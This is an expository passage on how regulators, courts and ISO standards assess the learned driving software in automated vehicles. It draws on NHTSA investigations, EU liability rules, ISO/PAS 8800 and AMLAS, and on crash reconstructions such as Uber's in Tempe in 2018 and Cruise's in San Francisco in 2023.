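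A series of similar crashes often prompts an investigation. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened one in September 2026 into openpilot, a driver assistance system from comma.ai, after five crashes in which cars hit stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring 11. The pattern suggests a shared weakness, but it does not establish whether the software failed to detect the stopped vehicles or detected them and did not brake. Drivers may also have relied on the system too much. NHTSA needs the company's data and answers to determine which of these happened.

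In its information requests, NHTSA typically asks for the manufacturer's own assessment of the alleged defect, including "the causal or contributory factor(s)" and the failure mechanism, which the crash form does not cover. In December 2025 it sent Waymo such a request about robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses. In the incident that prompted the investigation, a robotaxi in Atlanta stopped beside a bus that was letting children off, then drove around its front and along its other side. The car hit nobody, so the standing order did not require Waymo to report the incident, and NHTSA learned of it from the media.

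Waymo said that the bus in Atlanta had partly blocked the driveway the robotaxi was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. After further cases in Austin, Texas, it said it had found a software problem that contributed to them. In December it recalled the driving software of 3,067 vehicles. The recall notice described the defect by the behaviour it could cause: a vehicle could pass a stopped school bus while the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arm was out.

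The explanation for Atlanta is a causal claim that NHTSA can check. Camera recordings would show whether the lights were visible, and engineers could run the same scene with the lights in view to see whether the car waited. The explanation for Austin is much weaker because "a software problem" could mean that the system failed to detect the lights, detected them but did not treat them as a requirement to wait, or waited and then wrongly determined that it could go. Austin's school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, which suggests that the first fix did not address every cause.

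NHTSA may have learned more from Waymo's written answers than the public can see, because companies can claim confidentiality for those too. But the agency can close a case without a full explanation of what caused the behavior. A recall report must describe the defect, the risk and the remedy, and for a learned policy the remedy can be a retrained network that passes new tests.

Some of NHTSA's recent concerns also involve behaviour that seldom leads to a reportable crash. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency's head told companies in July to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm without a collision. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described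 federal work on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. Such requirements would give investigators a clearer standard for judging a vehicle's behaviour, but developers could still meet them without explaining what caused it.

### In-service reporting in the EU and under UN rules

In the EU, the approval process continues through reports on vehicles in use. Part 5 of Annex III to the regulation on driverless vehicles distinguishes critical from non-critical occurrences. A critical occurrence is a collision that happens while the automated driving system is engaged and in which somebody needs medical attention, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. Non-critical occurrences include faults, minor incidents and emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision.

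The manufacturer has three reporting duties:

- It must notify the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the European Commission of a critical occurrence without delay.
- Within one month, it must report occurrences on a set list that it needs to remedy.
- Every year, it must report on the listed occurrences to the authority that approved the vehicle. The list includes driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a safe stop when one was necessary.

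These categories are broader than NHTSA's because they do not depend on an impact. A European manufacturer's reports could include a robotaxi that drove past a school bus, or one that braked late and stopped just short of a pedestrian, even if nobody was hurt. The manufacturer has some discretion, since it must first recognise that an event was relevant to safety. As with recording triggers, if the system fails to detect a pedestrian at all, the manufacturer may find no trace of the event.

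The yearly report must also compare the vehicle's performance on the road with what the authority assessed before approval, which helps test the original safety argument. If the manufacturer had claimed that its car stops for any pedestrian who steps out at least 20 metres ahead, the collision at dusk, with 35 metres available, would contradict that claim. The manufacturer must say how it has dealt with significant new problems, and an authority could reasonably ask what caused them. But the regulation does not require the answer to go beyond the circumstances in which the car failed and the tests that the corrected version passed.

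UN Regulation 185 likewise requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, report serious occurrences promptly and report on safety at regular intervals. It links these duties to the safety case, which the manufacturer must revise when events on the road undermine it. Under Regulation 171's simpler rule, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturer must notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds.

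European crash reports go to authorities, and the EU regulation does not create a public database like NHTSA's. Outside researchers can therefore learn more about crashes in San Francisco than about comparable ones in Europe, even though a European authority may know more about what led up to a crash.

### Evidence in court under the Product Liability Directive

Injured people also need evidence to obtain compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It expressly treats software as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on evidence.

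The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it (Article 10(1)). A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The pedestrian at dusk would find it close to impossible to prove a defect in a driving network without the developer's data. The directive helps by letting a court order the developer to disclose evidence and by letting the court presume some of what the claimant cannot prove.

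Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The pedestrian could start with the police report and any images showing the car braked late, then ask for the full sensor recording, the software version and the results of earlier tests with dark clothing. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. It can protect these by, for example, restricting who sees the material.

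Article 9(6) goes further than access to raw data by letting a court require a party to present its evidence "in an easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. A list of two billion network parameters would be neither accessible nor understandable in this sense. A chart of what the system had detected at each moment would be far more helpful. But an explanation that is easy to understand may still misrepresent how the system made its decisions, and a judge would have no simple way to tell.

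If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective (Article 10(2)). The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Accelerating into a wall in normal use might count as an obvious malfunction, but braking 0.8 seconds late is harder to classify as one.

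Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold. First, the claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure of evidence, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Second, the claimant must show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mention a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". They add that the claimant does not have to explain the system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

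The pedestrian could satisfy both conditions without knowing anything about the network. The recordings show that the vehicle braked late, and a stopping-distance calculation shows that an earlier reaction would have prevented the collision, so the late reaction probably caused the injury. Whether the late reaction was a defect depends on what people are entitled to expect, and one possible measure is the UN's benchmark of a competent and careful driver.

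The developer may rebut any of these presumptions (Article 10(5)). It could show that a careful driver would also have reacted late because a parked van hid the pedestrian until the last moment, or show by experiment that the network had responded as soon as the pedestrian became visible. Evidence of a good safety record across the fleet would be less persuasive, because an average can hide a defect that appears only at dusk. A developer that can explain its policy therefore has an advantage in court over one that can only report its crash rate.

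When it is unclear whether a defect caused a crash, someone has to bear the consequences, and the developer is better placed than the pedestrian to do so. The developer chose the design, holds the network and the data, and can run experiments that might resolve the question. A company might still have to pay for a crash that no defect caused, merely because its software is hard to understand. The requirement to show that a defect is likely reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

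The right to evidence may not extend to new tests of a learned policy. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal. According to the recitals, this can include new documents that the defendant compiles from existing material, such as a timeline drawn from several logs. It is less clear that a court could use the article to make a developer rerun its network with the pedestrian in lighter clothing, since that would create evidence instead of disclosing it. A court-appointed expert might be able to run this test under national rules, but only if the developer had kept the exact version of the network. The directive does not require the developer to keep it, although claimants can generally sue for up to ten years after the product went on the market.

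## What ISO standards ask developers to show about learned components

Laws on approval, reporting and liability may require a developer to defend its learned driving policy before an authority or a court, but they give little guidance on how to analyse a trained network. Engineers take their methods largely from four ISO documents. ISO developed the newer ones to address dangers that the older ones left out.

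### ISO 26262 and faults

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C1 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A component with a lower sum gets no ASIL and falls under ordinary quality management.

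The paper, written by employees of the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a hazard that this rating can hide. A driver assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and a neural perception component checks whether the car is on one. If the component mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car offers hands-free driving where it was not designed to work, and may leave its lane. The paper rates this event S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so a team that looked only at ISO 26262 might not examine the component further.

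A robotaxi has no driver to correct a mistake, so its driving network would usually receive a high safety integrity level under ISO 26262. Meeting that level's requirements would still not rule out dangerous mistakes, because a network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat even when every chip and line of code works as intended. ISO 26262 focuses on departures from specified behaviour, and nobody specified how the network should recognise that pedestrian. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) concludes that the standard does not sufficiently cover such weaknesses in AI components.

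### ISO 21448 and functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what the system was designed or trained to do, such as poor recognition of dark clothing. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that activates that weakness, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The first version, a 2019 specification, covered only automation levels 1 and 2, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019). The 2022 standard extends to level 5.

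ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever an event's severity and controllability are both rated above zero, however rare the situation. The hands-free feature therefore needs this assessment despite its low ASIL rating. The developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk, for example that the system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and uses it to set test targets for each class of scenario.

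To find triggering conditions, engineers can vary the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD) one by one. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database for this purpose, based partly on an annex to the standard. It divides environmental conditions into weather and lighting, weather into rain, snow and fog, and each type of weather into light, medium and heavy. Such a list makes the search systematic, but it includes only conditions that people thought of. For example, if a network had learned to brake for white vans, no weather category would capture that triggering condition.

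The standard devotes little space specifically to machine learning. In a list of relevant documents, *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) names a single section of an annex, "Implications for Machine Learning".

### ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and the vehicle as a whole

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that can precede a full standard. According to its introduction, it extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. It adds guidance on training data, safety requirements for learned components, and monitoring after release. It also applies to AI that does not perceive the road, such as software that optimises an engine, which ISO 21448 does not cover.

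ISO acknowledges that it could not write detailed requirements, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project, so two developers could follow it and produce very different evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis for the vehicle. Developers of an automated driving system (ADS) can follow ISO/TS 5083 for that analysis. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification on the design, verification and validation of the whole system, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 was published.

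*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which it says has not been done for Level 3 systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes the same precondition and cites a call for research linking vehicle risk to component error rates.

The conversion is hard, as figures from Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate. They propose that the component that recognises motorways should make at most one false classification in ten hours, and their example target for the vehicle is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the vehicle travels 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so to meet the target, at most one in 1,000 false classifications can lead to an undesired event. Whether that holds depends on the driver, the traffic and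 the rest of the software, so testing the component alone cannot establish it.

An end-to-end network needs much less conversion because its output is the vehicle's planned path, so its errors are nearly the same as the vehicle's errors. But the developer loses the intermediate outputs that are easy to test and has to measure very rare events directly, which is why demonstrating a fatality rate took 30 million hours in the earlier calculation.

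### How a voluntary standard gains force

All four documents are voluntary, like other ISO standards, unless a contract or a law makes them binding. Carmakers, for example, expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262. The EU regulation on driverless vehicles does not make the documents binding, but it requires assessors to know ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, so they would probably question a manufacturer that ignored both. The regulation dates from 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. ISO briefed the UN working party on automated vehicles about the ISO/PAS 8800 project (ISO, 2021), and the working party agreed to receive updates.

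Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, but not if its developer only ignored a voluntary standard. An injured person could still cite the standard to show what safety the public was entitled to expect.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, want standards and regulations in this field to remain non-binding guidelines so that developers can try new methods. Making ISO/PAS 8800 compulsory would change less than it seems, because it contains so few detailed requirements that a manufacturer would mainly have to produce a reasoned argument. UN Regulation 185 already requires a safety case.

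### The cause-and-effect chain

ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 and offers only the contents list and introduction for free. This section's description of the clauses therefore comes mainly from *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers that cites them by number.

Clause 6.7.1 describes how a weakness in an AI component becomes a danger on the road. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error. The error can spread through the AI system and make the larger system fail, causing the vehicle to behave hazardously. The table applies this chain to the collision at dusk, assuming that poor recognition of dark clothing caused it.

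| Step | Modular system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian in a dark coat steps onto a dark road | The same |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector learned from too few images of dark clothing at dusk | The network learned from too few such encounters |
| AI error | The detector reports no pedestrian for 1.5 seconds | No separate, readable output |
| System failure | The planner receives no obstacle and keeps its speed | The network plans a path at unchanged speed |
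| Hazardous behaviour | The car starts braking 1.8 seconds after the pedestrian steps out | The same |

Even then, harm does not always follow, because the pedestrian might jump back in time.

Each step in the chain is a causal claim. From a log with a dark coat and a missed detection, engineers can conclude only that the two occurred together. In the modular system, they can test each step separately. They can lighten the coat in the recorded images and see whether the detector finds the pedestrian sooner. They can also add the undetected pedestrian to the planner's input and see whether the car brakes. If it doesn't, the planner also has a weakness.

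In the end-to-end system, engineers can easily change the coat and watch the planned path, but they have no labelled place to insert a pedestrian. They can show that dark clothing delayed the braking, but they may not learn whether the network failed to recognise the person or recognised them and predicted the wrong movement.

The insufficiency is harder to confirm in both designs. A developer could add images of dark clothing, retrain the network and check whether the error disappears. Retraining also changes many other things, so the error's disappearance would support the diagnosis but not prove it.

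### What the text requires and what the annexes suggest

A developer that claims to conform to an ISO document must meet its requirements but may disregard annexes marked "informative". All eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 are marked this way. Some clauses in the main text only explain concepts or list possible methods, so they are not requirements either.

| Subject | Main text | Informative annexes |
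|---|---|---|
| Explainability | No clause heading mentions it | Annex D treats it as a safety-related property; Annex G covers some techniques |
| Root causes | Safety analysis must identify AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies (13.3.1 to 13.3.3) | Annex E gives a worked hazard analysis; Annex F covers the identification of units within a network |
| Data completeness | Dataset requirements (11.3.6 and 11.3.7); completeness and representativeness as properties to examine | None devoted to datasets |
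| Monitoring in operation | Technical safety measures (14.6.2) and field data (14.7) | Annex G covers unfamiliar data and changing environments |
| Safety argument after an incident | Periodic re-evaluation (14.5); evaluation of field risk, retraining and re-approval (14.8) | Annex B gives an example structure for an argument |

A developer could apparently conform to the standard without computing any explanation of its network. The techniques in Annex G include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. ISO's August 2024 draft groups them with "training safety measures", alongside checks on which features a network has learned to use. The draft presents them as tools for improving a model, not as evidence that a developer must give an assessor.

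The clauses on safety analysis come closer to requiring an explanation, because a count of errors does not identify the insufficiency behind them. How much proof the clauses require is open to interpretation. Priyadershi and colleagues read them as requiring causal evidence in Pearl's sense, which shows what happens when someone changes a condition. They score explanation techniques on that basis, but acknowledge that this is their own choice and that the clauses only imply a duty to distinguish root causes from symptoms.

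A looser reading would let the developer simply report that its detector performs badly on dark clothing at dusk, while the stricter reading would require it to change the clothing and show that the output changes. The main text lists techniques suited to such an experiment, including causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis, but only as options. An assessor would have good engineering reasons to ask for the experiment, but would struggle to derive that requirement from the wording alone.

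Data can be complete only relative to a description of the inputs that the system should handle. Suppose a developer distinguishes four lighting conditions, five types of clothing and three types of road, which gives 60 combinations. By counting the training images for each combination, the developer might find only 12 that show dark clothing at dusk on an unlit road. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that the document also calls for links in both directions between each safety requirement and the data requirements that support it, so the developer could trace the gap back to the claim about pedestrians. Recordings for an end-to-end system often have no clothing labels, so its developer would first have to sort them with another tool.

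The rules on operation are based on the fact that training data never match the road exactly. Ullrich and colleagues discuss a monitoring method that compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. But the learned component can still make errors in scenes that look familiar.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a developer that modifies the AI system must have the new version re-approved before release. This re-approval is presumably the developer's own release decision, because a voluntary document cannot oblige a public authority to act. Earlier test results may no longer hold after a modification, as after any retraining.

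The safety argument needs the same attention after an incident. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* states that a deployed vehicle should never operate on an invalid argument, and it treats evidence from the road as the main reason to revise one. The dusk collision, for example, would invalidate the claim that the car stops for pedestrians who step out at least 20 metres ahead. Retraining could take weeks, and until it was finished the developer would have to restrict the cars, for example by excluding unlit roads at dusk from the ODD, and narrow the claim to match.

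### AMLAS, from the standard to the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument but offers only an example of its structure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out a more detailed method with six stages and 17 activities. Each stage ends with a pattern, a partly completed argument diagram that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of documentation.

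1. Scoping: engineers work out which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. Requirements: they translate these into terms that apply to a machine learning model.
3. Data: they specify, collect and check the data for training and testing.
4. Learning: they train the model and justify how they did so.
5. Verification: they test the model on data it did not meet in training.
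6. Deployment: they integrate the model into the vehicle and test it there.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a pedestrian crossing. The first stage requires the object detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The detector's model outputs boxes in an image, so the second stage turns this requirement into a limit on box size. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the developer needs another requirement for missed pedestrians.

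The second stage includes a check on the requirements themselves, because even numerical requirements can be unclear. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues require their motorway component to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it makes five classifications a second, it will make 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The ten-hour limit is therefore 1,800 times stricter, unless consecutive errors count as one.

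The stages also feed back into one another. When testing reveals conditions in which the model breaks a requirement, the team may have to collect more data or rewrite the requirement. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson et al., 2025) applies the method to a road-sign detector and stresses that the danger of an error depends on its setting. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it correctly reads a sign on a motorway exit but places it on the main carriageway, the car could stop abruptly in fast traffic.

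AMLAS covers only the learned component. It takes the vehicle's safety requirements and acceptable risk as given, and its first argument pattern includes an explicit assumption that engineers assigned the right requirements to the component. If they left out a requirement covering pedestrians outside crossings, the component's safety case could be complete even though the car might hit one of those pedestrians. The developer has to defend that assumption in the safety case for the whole vehicle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* adds that the method concentrates on development, so monitoring after release needs other guidance.

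End-to-end policies fit the method less well than object detectors do. The method mainly covers supervised learning completed before deployment, which includes imitation of human driving, and Hawkins and colleagues expect only parts of it to help with reinforcement learning. The second stage is a bigger problem because there are no bounding boxes to measure, so the developer would have to write requirements for the planned path, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians at each speed. An inspector could test these requirements, but the resulting argument would contain no claim that the network recognises people.

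### Explainability requirements at Daimler Truck

A developer could go beyond the standards and write its own requirements for explanations. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, observed eight practitioners at Daimler Truck trying to do this. The participants included researchers and development, product and safety engineers. They worked on Active Side Guard Assist, a real feature that detects people beside the truck.

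The researchers divided the task into three steps and compared three established techniques at each. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and group discussions followed.

| Step | Techniques | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what stakeholders need | Interviews, brainstorming, task analysis | No shared idea of what an explanation is; performance and safety took priority |
| Writing the requirements | Structured language, use case diagrams, graphs of competing goals | Requirements overlapped with transparency and fairness; nobody knew how to make them measurable |
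| Checking the requirements | User feedback, walkthroughs, compliance checks | Vague criteria; unclear legal terms; tension between transparency and confidentiality |

After the first step, the researchers and participants merged the results into one document, and the participants changed groups. The document then went through the other two steps, so the researchers could see how early problems affected later steps. Because the participants had not agreed on what an explanation should provide or for whom, they could not write testable requirements. When they checked the requirements they had written, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system.

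These preliminary results come from eight people at one company. None was a legal expert, which may explain some of the trouble with legal terms. The study also covered driver assistance rather than an ADS. Still, the participants knew the product well and had several techniques to choose from, so their difficulties more likely came from the lack of a shared definition than from any one technique.

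Developers can write a testable requirement once its purpose is clear. For an engineer investigating a learned policy, it might read: "When the system brakes for a cyclist, removing the cyclist from the recorded images must remove the braking in at least 95% of cases." A test team could run that check and catch a network that was responding to something other than the cyclist. A truck driver who wants to know why the vehicle has just braked would need a different requirement, probably about how quickly and clearly a display names the hazard.

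On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard on AI safety in road vehicles. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define common terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that later parts can refine for machine learning. Neither part's published scope mentions explainability.

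## How investigators reconstruct a crash

Investigators combine recorded data with experiments on the driving software to trace a crash through the chain of causes in ISO/PAS 8800. The developer usually starts because it has both the data and the software. In the United States, NHTSA may also look for a defect, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, may determine the probable cause and recommend changes. How much of the chain any of them can trace depends on which data survive and whether the software computed anything a person can read.

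### Building the timeline

Investigators first preserve the data, because a car that stays in service overwrites its old recordings and a software update replaces the network that was driving. They copy the car's storage and any data it sent to the developer's servers, and the developer keeps the software version involved. Investigators also compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, so that anyone can later check that the copy hasn't changed.

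Next, investigators align the clocks. Suppose a street camera and the car's log both show the car pulling away from a junction and, 60 seconds later, the impact. If the camera's clock is 2.40 seconds ahead of the car's at the first event and 2.46 seconds ahead at the second, it gains a thousandth of a second every second. Investigators can then convert any camera time between the two events to the car's time.

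Once the devices' records share a common clock, investigators can put the positions of the car and other road users on one timeline. If two devices measured the same quantity, such as speed, they can compare the measurements to check for errors.

Investigators then add what the software perceived and planned. Legally required recorders keep little of this, so most of it has to come from the developer's own logs. For an end-to-end system, those logs may hold only sensor data and the planned path.

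Finally, engineers run the recorded inputs through the same software and check that it produces the plan in the log. Then they change one condition and run it again. In the earlier example of the collision at dusk, where the car took 1.8 seconds to start braking, engineers could lighten only the pedestrian's coat. If the network's new plan starts braking after one second, the dark coat delayed the braking in that encounter.

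### What the replay of a learned policy needs

Many driving networks carry some memory from one moment to the next, and some choose among possible actions at random. The action at time $t$ can then be written as

$$a_t = f_\theta(o_t, h_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $o_t$ for the sensor data, $h_{t-1}$ for the memory left over from the previous moment and $\varepsilon_t$ for a random number. A replay is certain to reproduce the original action only if all of these match.

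The weights must be the exact ones in the car at the time of the crash, in compressed form if the developer compressed them for the car's computer. The sensor data must be the raw data the network received, not compressed copies. Engineers can restore the network's memory by starting the replay well before the crash, so that the network builds it up again.

Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the developer did not log the seed, a replay shows only one of the things the network might have done. Engineers can still run the encounter 1,000 times and report how often the car brakes late, but they can't tell which run matches the crash.

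Hardware matters because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculation can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips may add the many terms in a network in different orders. The results usually differ only slightly, but that can be enough to change a close choice between braking and steering. Timing can also differ between the replay and the drive. If the car's computer was overloaded and skipped a camera image, a replay that includes the image gives the network information it didn't have on the road.

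EU law addresses part of this problem for the simulations that support an approval. The European Commission's regulation on driverless vehicles sets criteria for assessing the virtual tools that manufacturers use to validate their systems. Under these criteria, manufacturers must be able to re-run stochastic simulation models, which have random elements, and get the same results. This requirement does not oblige them to make the vehicle's own decisions repeatable or to log the seeds that their cars use on the road.

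### Where replay breaks down

A replay stays close to reality only until the altered plan differs from the original. Suppose the network, when shown the lighter coat, brakes at 7 m/s² from 1.0 seconds instead of 1.8. By the time the real car started braking, the simulated car would be 2.2 metres further back and 20 km/h slower. The recorded images would then show the road from the wrong position, and the pedestrian would move exactly as before, even though a real pedestrian might have jumped clear of a slower car.

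Altered replay is therefore good evidence about the first change in the plan, but much weaker evidence about whether the pedestrian would have escaped injury. To estimate whether the pedestrian would have been hurt, engineers need a simulator that generates new images as the car moves and predicts how people react. The result depends on those predictions as well as on the driving software.

Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. A rendered night street, for example, may lack the glare of wet asphalt. As a control, engineers render the original scene unaltered and check that the network behaves as it did on the recorded data. If it doesn't, a change in behaviour after they lighten the coat could come from the rendering.

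Altering only one condition is difficult. If engineers erase a pedestrian but leave the shadow, or lighten a coat and leave an unnatural edge around it, the network may respond to the flaw instead of the intended change. If it responds the same way when engineers make the change by several different methods, the flaw is a less likely explanation.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator on board to supervise. Uber gave the NTSB the system's records of the whole trip and, at investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. Investigators checked Uber's vehicle motion data against data in Volvo's own control modules and found them consistent.

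From these records the NTSB built a timeline of how the software had classified the woman. The main entries are below.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane | None |
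| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Alert sounds; plan for gradual slowdown |

The car was slowing slightly during the last few seconds, but only for a planned right turn. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

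Investigators could interpret the log only by knowing how the system was designed. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving sideways across the road. It predicted instead that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once only hard braking could have prevented the collision, the software delayed braking for a second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to intervene.

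The braking limits in the report show why those wrong predictions mattered. Uber limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s² per second. With those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, the log still shows a bicycle moving along the next lane.

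Investigators could not have reconstructed the crash from video alone. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but in the forward-facing recordings she first becomes visible, shoes first, about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the hour of the crash found visibility considerably better than the video suggested.

Volvo and Uber each examined whether a different system would have changed the outcome. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's installation had switched off, against 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking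 more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had made extensive changes by then, so its result supports the new version as a whole but doesn't show which old weakness mattered most. Running the old software with only one change, so that it kept each object's tracking history, would have isolated the effect of discarding that history.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the failure of the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, to monitor the road and the system. Using the logs, NTSB separately found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of its system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path. An investigator can therefore have a detailed technical explanation of a system's errors and still attribute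 the probable cause to a person's conduct.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

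Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, which happened one car length ahead in the next lane. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian.

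The dragging had a different cause. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's location. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop. An investigation that ended at the first impact would have missed these errors.

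Regulators at first received an incomplete account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that one of the department's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the forward movement and the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to Electrek (2024), Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that internet connection problems had cut off part of it. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, commenting on the findings, notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later 30-day report to NHTSA (Smith, 2024).

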